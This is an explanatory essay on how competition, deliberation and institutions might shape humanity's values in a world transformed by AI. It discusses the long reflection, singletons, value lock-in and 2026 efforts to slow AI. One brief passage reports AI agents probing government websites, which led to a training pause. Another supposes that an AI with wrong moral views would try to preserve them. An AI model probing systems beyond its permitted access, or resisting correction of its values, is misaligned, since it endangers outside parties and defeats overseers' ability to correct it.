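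Christiano thought that a careful person could get some of the benefit of competition without competing. She would look for choices that would make her lose in open competition and ask whether she still endorsed them. If Alice refuses to plant a better variety of wheat, she can ask whether she has a principle against it or just hasn't bothered to learn how. But he feared that most people aren't careful enough to do this on their own, and might do better if someone forced them to.

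### How much could bad deliberation cost?

Christiano wrote that he was often grateful that some dysfunctional norms would probably become obsolete, and that he found it a bit scary to imagine a world in which people could only wait for someone to "snap out of it". In reply to that remark, Wei Dai raised the possibility that people learned to deliberate as well as they do only because of competition, and that hardly anyone knows how to do it without competition. He said that our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match European living standards. He argued that without strong pressure of the right kind, societies can quickly backslide or drift, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

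The history of rivalry between European states supports only part of this, since dissidents seem to have benefited more from having somewhere to flee than from one state defeating another. But Wei Dai's argument could still hold even if war didn't directly improve anyone's reasoning, because some societies could have found good habits by luck and then spread them by winning.

He also asked how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly. They might never recover from a mistake, or someone might talk them into a bad idea and they might then tell their AI systems to make it permanent. His own estimate was "easily >50%". He added that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying how to define manipulation and spread good habits of thought, but almost nobody was.

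Christiano agreed that the problem was neglected. He considered it about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. But he was considerably more optimistic. He thought they disagreed mainly about how many people go wrong. The optimistic view is that a few do and competition weeds them out, while the pessimistic view is that nearly everyone does and only competition makes progress possible.

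He guessed that humanity would lose about 10 per cent of potential value through "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through "hard" ones. Competitive discipline might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. On these figures, giving up that discipline completely would lose about 5 per cent of the future's potential value. That is a large loss in absolute terms, but decoupling could still be worthwhile if competition would otherwise cause a larger one by distorting people's values. The loss from decoupling could be much larger on Wei Dai's figure, but he didn't estimate how much of the loss competition would prevent.

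Christiano thought the easy losses would come mainly from people locking in a poor view before they had time to abandon it, so he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment. He saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. He considered the possibility, which would support Wei Dai's side, that communist China changed course only because it was failing to solve basic material problems. If so, a rich and secure society with equally bad ideas might never change. He found little support for this, and he pointed out that many stories of backsliding depend on violence and insecure property.

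China's history gives some support to both of them. The Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and the famine helped push the government to retreat from its worst farming policies in the early 1960s. Then, in 1966, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, another disastrous mistake, partly to defeat rivals within the party.

Wei Dai replied that he was describing what he saw around him in 2021, not claiming direct evidence of permanent backsliding, which would be hard to find without seeing the far future. In local policy discussions, people openly attacked their opponents' characters and gave arguments more or less weight according to the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him were certain that hacked voting machines had stolen the presidential election. One of them, whom he had trusted with much of his money, feared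 for Dai's life because he was going to get a COVID vaccine.

These are anecdotes from a country where parties compete for votes and broadcasters for viewers, so they are weak evidence about what happens when competition stops. They do suggest that competition for attention may not correct mistakes at all, since a commentator who miscounts votes may gain an audience. Military competition can punish a similar mistake, because a general who miscounts the enemy may lose the battle.

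Wei Dai also asked Christiano why he expected people to recover from bad ideas, and whether he had a mechanism in mind. He suggested two mechanisms that work against recovery. People adopt some beliefs as signals, so standards of reasoning can change as aimlessly as fashions in clothes. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good habits, as he thought cable news and social media had done.

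Christiano's picture of the future partly answers the second worry. He imagined people changing slowly, raising one generation after another, and avoiding technology they couldn't yet understand. Wei Dai doubted that many would choose to live that way. Even if they did, their standards would already have drifted by the time they withdrew, and they might never recover what they had lost.

### Thinking for status

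In a separate comment, Wei Dai raised a problem that secure property wouldn't solve. People think and talk partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich, which helps them gain allies, partners and better jobs. He asked what would happen to that motive, and to discussion without it, if AI systems took over competition. He said he had no good picture of the result and didn't know how to extrapolate from how well people had deliberated in the past.

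Some of the motive to compete would probably survive even if people no longer had to earn a living, because they might still want one another's respect. Alice's AI can earn money for her, but if it also writes her philosophy, her neighbours may admire the AI instead of her. Charles Darwin never needed a job because his family was rich, and he worked on natural selection for about twenty years without publishing it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing much the same idea, and Darwin published the *Origin* the following year. His money gave him time to collect evidence, but the prospect of losing credit for the idea got him to finish.

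Whether this keeps them honest depends on what earns respect. Wei Dai described LessWrong as a bubble in which people gain status by noticing where others haven't been careful or sceptical enough. He was grateful for it and half-jokingly called it the one true form of moral progress, but admitted that it must look as absurd to outsiders as any other status game. A community that admires loyalty would instead reward people for defending a mistake more fervently.

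More recently, Wei Dai has described morality as largely a status game that is hard to discuss. Hardly anyone wants to admit to holding a moral view because it impresses people, and saying that others do so tends to lower one's own standing. He thinks this may be impossible to fix, however much philosophy or technology advances. When a critic suggested that people could learn to care less about status, Dai doubted that this was possible or safe, since much of human morality seems to depend on concern for status.

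### A model of drift

A simple model with invented numbers shows when competition would help. Let *X* be the distance between a society's present view and the view its members would endorse after full reflection. Zero is ideal, and *X* can be positive or negative because people can go wrong in either direction. Over a short time Δ*t*, *X* changes by

Δ*X* = −*d* · *X* · Δ*t* − *k* · (*X* − *f*) · Δ*t* + *σ* · *ε* · √Δ*t*.

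Deliberation pulls *X* towards zero with strength *d*. Competition pulls it with strength *k* towards *f*, the view whose holders tend to win. The last term is random drift, where *σ* sets the size and *ε* is a new random number each time, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. As the time steps become very short, the long-run average of *X*² approaches

(*kf* / (*d* + *k*))² + *σ*² / (2(*d* + *k*)).

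The first part is the bias that competition adds by pulling people towards whatever wins. The second is the error left by drift, which shrinks as either pull gets stronger. Without competition, *k* is zero, so the bias disappears, but only deliberation is left to limit the drift. This table uses *σ* = 1, *k* = 0.1 and *f* = 3.

| Pull of deliberation (*d*) | Mean squared error with competition | Mean squared error without competition |
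|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.4 | 25 |
| 0.125 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Removing competition helps only if deliberation corrects its own mistakes well enough. When *d* is 0.02, people take about 35 periods to undo half of a mistake through deliberation. Mistakes build up faster than people can correct them, and competition does more good by limiting the buildup than harm by pulling people in the wrong direction. When *d* is 0.2, people undo half of a mistake in three or four periods, and competition does more harm than good.

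The break-even point also depends on how bad the winning view is. If *f* is 2 instead of 3, competition reduces the error no matter how strong deliberation is. Someone who thinks fairly good values usually win might therefore want to keep some competition even among very wise people.

The table assumes that removing competition doesn't change how well people deliberate, and Christiano and Wei Dai seem to disagree about that too. If people reason well mainly because rivals and critics keep them alert, removing competition might cut *d* from 0.2 to 0.02, and the error would rise from 2.7 to 25. If competition mostly makes people hurried and defensive, as Christiano's description of its effects suggests, removing it might raise *d* from 0.02 to 0.2, and the error would fall from 10.4 to 2.5. The slower pace of life he describes could also help by reducing drift. If it halved *σ*, the error without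 competition would be 6.25 even with *d* at 0.02, compared with 10.4 with competition and ordinary drift.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities for moral views. The model also assumes that reflection would lead everyone to one fixed view, and that a society can always recover from its mistakes. If someone locked in the prevailing view at a random moment, the society would keep whatever error it had then.

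### Robin Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson, the economist who modelled the race to colonise space, believes the customs of rich societies are already drifting in harmful directions. In his theory, cultural group selection spreads useful customs and weeds out harmful ones. If this selection weakens, harmful customs can build up, much as harmful mutations can in a small, sheltered population of animals.

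In its latest form, the theory gives competition a larger role. Early human groups developed norms against violence, boasting and forming factions, which kept rivalry within the group from becoming too destructive. People came to call following these norms "good" and secretly competing for power "evil", though Hanson doesn't necessarily endorse those judgments. He argues that our ancestors became clever mostly by plotting with allies while seeming to serve the group. Later, war drove most cultural change among farming peoples, and capitalism has driven most of it in industrial societies. In each period, the norms of "good" behaviour adapted to the harsher competition. Religions came to support wars, for example, and early industrial societies relaxed their norms to allow money and markets a larger role.

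Hanson thinks this pattern began to break down in the twentieth century. Nations restrained capitalism, and after the Second World War activists gained more influence over both nations and capitalism. People who were now rich, healthy and safe could return to attitudes that came naturally to foragers. He expects customs to become steadily less adaptive in parts of life where capitalism has little influence and everyone faces pressure to conform.

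Hanson's main example is falling birth rates. In most rich countries, women have well under 2.1 children each, roughly the number that would keep the population stable. If they had 1.4, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations about an eighth of the population would remain. Hanson thinks fast-growing, inward-looking groups such as the Amish could eventually replace the present civilisation. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers have been doubling roughly every 20 years. Another 200 years at that rate would bring them to about 400 million, though many things could slow their growth before then.

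He proposes letting capitalism run more of life. Investors might pay parents to raise children who would later earn the investors a profit, or they might run governments as businesses. He does not expect human-level AI to stop the drift directly, but he takes some hope from capitalists building and owning it.

Other people explain the birth rates without drift. Contraception made it easier to have fewer children, schooling made each child more expensive, and women gained other things to do with their lives. Many parents have compared large and small families and chosen a small one. The epidemiologist Daniel Smith's objection to cultural group selection also applies here. People who can evaluate and redesign their customs don't depend entirely on selection to improve them. A return to forager attitudes also looks more like a response to wealth than a random walk, because its direction is predictable.

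One reader asked Hanson why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" traits are so adaptive. This overlooks his claim that successful competitors hide what they are doing and keep most of the group's norms. Another reader objected that "good" and "bad" are our beliefs about what leads to survival or extinction. That would largely remove Hanson's contrast between goodness and success, but many people would say that a group can survive by doing terrible things.

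Hanson and Wei Dai also measure drift from different points. Hanson calls a custom maladaptive if it makes a culture less likely to survive and spread, which in the model means distance from *f*. Wei Dai worries about distance from zero, the view people would endorse on reflection. A country that gives up conquest, or lets women choose how many children to have, may be moving away from *f* and towards zero. Falling birth rates are therefore poor evidence that people are thinking worse.

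Still, Hanson has a good reply. A society can't go on deliberating without successors, so anyone who values open inquiry needs to combine it with customs that let it last. That would mean leaving behind enough people who want to continue it, which is a much weaker requirement than letting capitalism run most things.

### Criticism without a contest

People could try to keep their rivals' criticism without the danger of losing everything to them. Bernard Manin, in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that free speech and a varied group of people don't ensure that people will hear opposing arguments, so someone has to arrange it. He proposes holding debates for and against a decision, separate from electoral competition, and thinks they would help people understand their choices and treat the minority with respect.

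Shapiro would probably doubt that such debates could replace a contest for office. Debates give people better criticism but little extra reason to act on it, whereas a party that ignores a good objection may lose the next election. Better criticism might be enough for someone like Darwin, who collected objections to his own theory, but Christiano's careless Alice wouldn't attend the debates.

### Could people solve metaphilosophy?

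Solving metaphilosophy would be a more ambitious replacement for the discipline of competition. If Alice and Bob had a reliable way to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, they could find the flaw in an argument for monuments without waiting to see whose community prospered. In the 2021 exchange, Wei Dai allowed that people might not need a technical solution if they could agree on good habits of thought and get enough people to adopt them.

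Wei Dai's later comments are gloomier. He wrote that putting a society on course for a very good future seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone agrees on the right way to reflect. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, he suggested that defending people against AI persuasion may require the same breakthrough. He thought the breakthrough might take at least several decades, judging by the slow progress of comparable fields such as metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

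In 2026 Forethought interviewed him for its podcast. The questions included whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial decisions about the long-run future, and whether well-designed institutions could lead to a good future without philosophical agreement. One blogger, chelsea (2026), found the conversation interesting but thought it assumed analytic moral realism, roughly the view that moral facts exist independently of us and that philosophers can find them by rigorous argument. The blogger wondered why nobody had founded a computational school of philosophy, as mathematicians had helped found the analytic one.

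Another of Wei Dai's critics thinks Dai may be confusing uncertainty with indecision, which can feel the same. If Alice is uncertain how many trees are on her land, more research can settle the question. Indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning is more like not knowing whether to play chess or draughts, where Alice has to choose. On this view, part of metaphilosophy calls for a decision instead of a discovery, and it may be less difficult than Dai believes.

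But if there is no correct way to do philosophy, people may have more reason to think about it before they delegate it. An AI that picks a way of reasoning for Alice would then be making a choice she might have made differently, whereas an AI that counts her trees has a correct answer to find.

Other objections concern the project's scope. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", since thinking hard enough about any problem eventually leads to it. In a more recent discussion, another commenter argued that politics, moral trade and early agreements could secure perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of the future's value even if people never agreed about morality. The same commenter worried that people would use a very general, unsolved problem to justify costly policies such as a pause in AI development. Someone else replied that at least a few people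 should work on metaphilosophy in case everyone is judging the existing plans by bad standards. This seems reasonable, because a few researchers cost very little compared with a pause.

More philosophy could also make things worse. One critic told Wei Dai that intellectuals have often been the most fervent believers in rigid ideologies, while other people took the same ideas less seriously. Wei Dai answered that he wanted careful philosophy, which is rarer. He blamed careless reasoning for social Darwinism and for Sun Yat-sen's attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a democracy almost overnight. He credited careful reasoning with the idea that something isn't good just because it is natural, and with making many AI researchers wary of programming in a single moral theory. The critic suspected that Wei Dai was counting reasoning as careful only when it turned out well. To answer this objection,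 Wei Dai would need a way to recognise careful philosophy before seeing its results, and finding one is a large part of the problem he wants to solve.

Status could distort this work too. Dai worries that a movement to solve such problems would attract people whose jobs and reputations would come to depend on having good solutions, and that this would make them overconfident. He thinks the movement should admit from the start that there may not be enough time to solve these problems without a long pause in AI development.

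### Could AI correct people's reasoning?

If AI were good at philosophy, it might do several decades of philosophy much faster than people could. Wei Dai doubts this will happen on its own, and considers automating philosophy one of the hardest problems in AI safety. Another writer with this concern imagined humanity with the science and technology of 1960 but the philosophy of 1460. Companies have stronger financial reasons to automate science than philosophy, and philosophy may require different abilities.

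Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, giving a chance of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. A general ability to reason may be enough, since evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction and yet we can do some philosophy. The essay rates current systems as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. It also concedes that more intelligence might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started with wrong beliefs could remain just as wrong.

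People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and one of the essay's proposals relies on this. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers would use the grades to train systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on.

This could work if each generation recognises real improvement. But the graders might also reward a style of argument they happen to like, and later graders would inherit that taste. Suppose each generation adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and nobody corrects the errors. After 25 generations the typical error would be 5, the same as in the model when deliberation is weak and competition is absent. Training several separate lines of AI and comparing their conclusions would reveal some of the errors, but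 fewer if all the lines had learned from the same human writing.

The essay describes a proposal by Carl Shulman as more promising. Developers would build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. Some might rely on intuitions about particular cases, and others on simple general theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performers about philosophy.

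Shulman's plan keeps some of the correction that competition provides for Christiano's three people. A method that worked like Bob's community would fail the forecasting tests, and people could stop trusting it without anybody losing land. Because the contest is between methods, it gives no direct advantage to whoever most wants power, although companies might still compete to have their own system chosen.

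Like the harvest, though, the tests can miss moral errors. Two systems could get the same scores for forecasting rainfall and proving theorems while disagreeing about whether a beetle's suffering matters. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good methods may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and suggests combining the views of several top systems to limit the influence of any one system's quirks. But if most of those systems had learned from people who ignored beetles' suffering, their combined answer would probably ignore it too.

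## What institutions could keep competition from deciding humanity's values?

If most AI advisers had learned to ignore beetles, people would need time to notice the mistake and enough freedom to correct it. Institutions might provide both by keeping competition from settling a moral question before anyone had thought about it, and by preventing whoever was in charge from making a mistake permanent. The table compares five proposals.

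| Proposal | What it mainly blocks | Who enforces it | How people correct errors | How it could cause lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Selection, by stopping races for weapons and territory | Governments, through a few binding treaties or a world state | Debate, and comparison between societies | People get used to waiting, or a minority blocks its end |
| Single world authority | Selection and threats | The authority itself | Its own elections, courts or rules | Its rulers or founding rules become permanent |
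| Secure property and agreed shares of space | Selection by conquest, and threats against property | Courts, treaties and strong defences | Each owner corrects only their own mistakes | The first division lasts forever |
| Communities with a right to leave | The power of local rulers over their members | An authority above the communities | Members move away | Communities keep their children ignorant of other ways to live |
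| Safe competition with temporary limits | War and hasty commitments | Governments acting together | States lose residents to better ones | Governments keep renewing the limits |

None of them offers much protection against persuasion, because people who deliberate together have to be able to change one another's minds.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord put the long reflection in the middle of a three-part plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keep it there. People would then take their time to work out what they wanted. They would wait until then to do things they couldn't undo, such as redesigning human biology.

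In interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), William MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. He compared this to thinking before choosing a career. He wanted people to commit to as little as possible in the meantime, even about how to do moral philosophy. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would judge those arguments and hand over decisions only gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what was right and then do it.

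Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, objected that irreversible change is far too common for anyone to stop it. For example, millions of people reshaped cities around cars without a vote, by buying a car, moving to a suburb or giving up the tram, and rebuilding those cities now would be very expensive. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thought this control would deserve to be called "world government". He also feared that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it proper. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

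Stocker had raised similar doubts in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He warned that the steps needed to reach such a state, including new and perhaps authoritarian governments, might be irreversible. He also asked why people who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

One reader replied to Hanson that people could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse. Hanson answered that the line is unclear, because with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction. He is right that the line is blurred, but governments could still agree on a short list of forbidden acts. A ban on launching probes to other stars would need much less policing than a ban on suburbs. Such a list is closer to what Ord had in mind. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord guessed that humanity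 would be safest with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

Another defender said MacAskill and Ord meant that thousands of years would be worth spending if people needed that long to be almost sure of the right answer, not that they would need that long. Someone else pointed out that people lived with very little change for most of history, so they could probably do it again. That makes the long reflection more feasible, but it also supports Hanson's fear that people would settle into it. A fixed end date might help. If the period ended after 50 years unless nine-tenths of voters extended it, a small minority could block an extension.

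*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a problem that an end date wouldn't solve. MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out economic growth during the long reflection, but a ban on expanding into space would eventually limit it. Once the economy stops growing, one person can become richer only if someone else becomes poorer. People would put more effort into political manoeuvring and use moral arguments to claim a larger share, so competition would return to the discussion that the arrangement was supposed to protect. MacAskill wanted to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, but that wouldn't solve this problem, because people can sincerely believe theories of justice that would give them more land.

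The post's historical example, Japan, is weaker. Japan largely closed itself to foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s, and the post claims that no great intellectual advance resulted. But Japan had two centuries of peace, widespread schooling and original mathematics in that time, and its rulers had closed the country to keep control, not to encourage free debate.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since adopted a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks won't be enough when advanced AI creates many huge problems at once. He compares people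 aiming for viatopia to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they know where they are going.

His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. Society should also keep many possible futures open, arrange its discussions so that better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

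The last of these conditions is in tension with keeping options open. If Alice and Bob write a constitution under which no majority can abolish free debate, they have locked that rule in. They might reasonably accept this, because free debate gives people a chance to discover their other mistakes. MacAskill (2025) similarly argues in *Better Futures* that an AI with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about morality may correct itself, whereas one with slightly wrong moral views will probably try to preserve them.

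MacAskill left the institutions to later essays, so viatopia can't yet pass or fail the tests in the table. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) had already criticized his earlier work for showing little theoretical interest in institutions and treating political experiments mainly as a source of cultural and intellectual diversity. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that both viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice, and recommends adapting existing liberal institutions instead.

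That is sensible advice where those institutions still work. Courts, elections and a free press have a record that people can study, and viatopia has none. But that record comes from a time when governments needed citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and AI may remove much of that need.

### A single world authority

The most direct way to restrain competition is a "singleton", which Nick Bostrom described in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006). It is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It could also be a set of global rules with an effective way to enforce them, so it wouldn't necessarily have to manage local matters such as schools.

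A singleton could stop arms races, enforce early agreements and prevent fast-growing groups from taking everyone else's resources. But people would have no foreign country to flee to and no rival state to compare it with. Past tyrannies have often ended when a ruler died or lost a war. A singleton would have no one to lose a war to, and AI might keep a dead ruler's instructions in force. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's warning that advanced AI could let those in power lock in their values indefinitely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers the possibility that people could stabilise many features of society, in any of many different forms, for millions or trillions of years. Much would then depend on who happened to be in charge at the beginning.

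A singleton might also appear without anyone planning it. MacAskill describes how a company or government that builds superintelligent AI could gradually become something like a world government. Its managers would have to decide whose orders the AI should obey, and would probably give the final say to their own board. If the AI's labour then grew to more than 99 per cent of the economy, the board would be making decisions for the world. He thinks a single project would be safer if a coalition of democracies or the whole world ran it, or if one country led but divided power among several companies.

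Joe Carlsmith described the central dilemma in a 2025 talk. If power-maximising values would win an open contest, people have to stop anyone from creating AI with those values or keep such AI from becoming too strong. They might have to limit reproduction, new technology, weapons or space travel. An authority that did this would need to foresee which values were dangerous, survive internal quarrels and cope with surprises from outside. It would also have to watch for officials, including its own inspectors, who had come to love power for its own sake.

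An authority with those abilities could easily become a tyranny. Even a mild one might act like an old guild, keeping newcomers out and seeing no reason to improve. Carlsmith compared the policy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. He also warned that people who want more control tend to imagine the version they would choose, but may get a worse one.

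Carlsmith still concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against power-maximising values. Someone in the audience suggested banning only those values and permitting all others. He agreed that a narrower target would help, provided people had also checked the other ways good values might lose. A narrow ban would leave most people freer to live as they liked, but it might not reduce surveillance much, because inspectors looking for one forbidden kind of AI would still have to look inside all the others.

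### Dividing property and space

People would have less need to control competition if competitors could no longer take anything from them. In 2009 Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thought humans could prosper if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law that they used among themselves, because any robot that robbed a human would weaken the law that protected its own property. But powerful groups can make exceptions, as slave-owning societies did when they protected property carefully while denying that some people could own any.

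Property rights could extend to space. In an interview, MacAskill suggested dividing the universe among the 10 billion people alive, which might give each 1,000 galaxies, and then letting them trade. An owner could grow as slowly as she liked in her galaxies if others couldn't cross the border. MacAskill expected a fairly good outcome, but he wasn't sure anyone could enforce the division. He also worried that if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it.

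The division itself would be a form of lock-in. People born after the settlement, and any AIs that people later decided had moral rights, would own nothing unless the rules provided for them. Christiano doubted that people could understand the situation well enough to draw up a good settlement directly. He thought it would be better to agree on a decision process flexible enough to handle unforeseen circumstances.

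A smaller agreement might be urgent much earlier. MacAskill points out that a small group could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined by seizing resources within the solar system. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A temporary promise not to claim those resources would limit how far anyone could get ahead while people negotiated.

### Why waiting is cheap together and costly alone

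Christiano doubted that people would get the ten years or more of deliberation he had imagined, but a delay of that length would lose very little. He estimated that each year of delay in colonising space would lose about a billionth of the universe's total value. At that rate, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million, and a 10,000-year delay would lose one part in 100,000. If 10,000 years of thought made the future 0.01 per cent better, the gain would be ten times the loss from the delay.

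A party that waits alone risks losing far more than it would if everyone waited. Suppose Alice and Bob would each get half of everything if they set out together, and unclaimed stars belong to whoever reaches them first. If they both wait ten years, each loses five billionths of the total. If only Alice waits, Bob's probes could reach every star before hers, and she could lose her entire half, which is 100 million times as much.

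Agreeing on shares would remove most of the danger, because Bob would gain almost nothing by leaving early if he couldn't keep Alice's half. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that a late start might matter less, since journeys of thousands of years could vary a lot in length. Christiano thought speed would matter mainly for nearby stars, and he expected people to give up first-come rules before they colonised anything.

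Leaving early could also cut people off from one another. Bob's probes could claim distant galaxies and wait for instructions, but some would travel beyond the reach of any later message, so he would have to decide before launch what those probes should do.

Waiting does little harm only if people survive it. As *What is existential security* explains, even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain if it continues for long enough. With a risk of one in 10,000 each year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. In each of those years, the expected loss from this risk would be about 100,000 times the loss from delaying colonisation. This is why Ord wanted humanity to reach safety before reflection. Some of Hanson's readers added that staying on one planet could be dangerous, since a single disaster might kill everyone.

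Christiano's figure also applies only to space. Halting all new technology would harm people alive today much more, because some would die of diseases that the technology could have cured.

### Slowing AI in 2026

Recent attempts to slow AI development show how hard it is for rivals to agree to wait. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the AI company Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which is Alice's reason for not waiting alone. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators and OpenAI promised to do the same, but those promises did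 not set a common pace. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit reported is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed to further talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents.

The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause may prevent an accident, but engineers who use it to work on security are not working out what people should value. The pause doesn't require anyone else to do that either, so someone would have to organise the discussion separately.

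### Communities that people can leave

Robert Nozick wanted people to be able to try different values without first agreeing on which were best. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he doubted that any one society could be ideal for everybody and imagined many communities living by their own rules, including strict ones, as long as members were free to leave. People would abandon the communities they disliked, which would filter out bad ideas without anyone having to design a perfect society.

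Communities still compete for members under this arrangement, but Alice's village can lose people to Bob's without losing a war. The arrangement doesn't prevent selection, since a community can also grow by having more children, as the Amish do. Nozick accepted that a central authority might have to stop communities from attacking one another and to protect each person's right to leave. He also saw a difficulty with children, who need to know about other ways of life before they can choose one.

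The history of the American South suggests that a right to leave can protect the people who use it and give them a voice elsewhere, without doing much to reform the place they left. Between about 1910 and 1970, roughly six million Black Americans left the region, many of them to escape segregation and violence as well as poverty. Some employers raised wages or improved conditions to keep their workers. But some local officials tried to stop people from leaving by arresting recruiters or pulling travellers off trains, and segregation remained in force for decades. Protest, court rulings and federal law did much more to end it, though the migrants' departure also helped, partly because they could vote in the North.

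MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that migration during a long reflection would provide some evidence about which societies were better. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* agrees that decisions to move are unusually credible, but gives an example in which they mislead. One society raises many children, who then move to a slightly happier society that raises none. Counting migrants would make the childless society look better, although it couldn't last without the other society's children.

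MacAskill also thought international rules might have to stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the rest. The post objects that once the most attractive country reached its population limit, nobody else could move there. Migration would then no longer give the evidence it was supposed to give about where people want to live.

### Safe competition and temporary limits

Christiano had no settled view about how much competition to keep. He hoped for a mixed arrangement that would preserve some competitive discipline while avoiding the worst effects of competition. For example, states might agree not to fight wars but still compete to be "a great place to live", which would give them a reason to notice if their hospitals were bad.

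Competition of this kind has sometimes encouraged moral change. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, when it was a thinly populated American territory, and some of its legislators hoped this would attract settlers. But the same pressure can lead a state to please only people who can move. It may cut taxes for rich foreigners while neglecting its poor, or keep food cheap by mistreating animals, which can't emigrate. Safe competition therefore corrects errors about what mobile people want, and other institutions would have to look after everyone else. Safe competition also depends on some way to punish a state that goes back to war, so it needs at least the minimal rules Ord proposed.

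Christiano favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment until people had shown a reasonably high level of competence. Such restrictions might stop Alice from ordering her AI to plant forests forever even if she later changed her mind. He counted the danger of people binding themselves too early among his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought dictatorships accounted for only a small part of that danger, and he wasn't sure whether a global democracy would be any safer.

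Nozick, by contrast, thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Christiano admitted that his restrictions were paternalistic. The argument for the restrictions is stronger when a commitment will outlast the person who makes it. Alice's descendants, for example, would have to live among her trees without having agreed to it.

A ban on all binding commitments would go too far, because fair early agreements depend on them. The restriction could allow commitments about how to treat other people but forbid commitments about what to value. Alice could then bind herself never to seize Bob's half, but she couldn't bind herself to keep wanting forests. Some cases would fall in between, such as a promise to keep a piece of land sacred to both their communities.

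Commitments could also expire. The American constitution of 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. The expiry date allowed a later generation to undo part of a terrible bargain over slavery, and Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first permitted day. But the deadline also encouraged a rush. South Carolina reopened its slave trade in 1803, and traders brought in around 40,000 captives before the ban. MacAskill worries about a related problem with temporary agreements on AI or space, since people might spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal.

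Somebody would also have to judge when people had become competent enough to do without the restrictions. A government that gained power from the restrictions would have a reason to keep judging its citizens unready. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot might judge more fairly, since its members' role would end after the vote, whichever way they voted.
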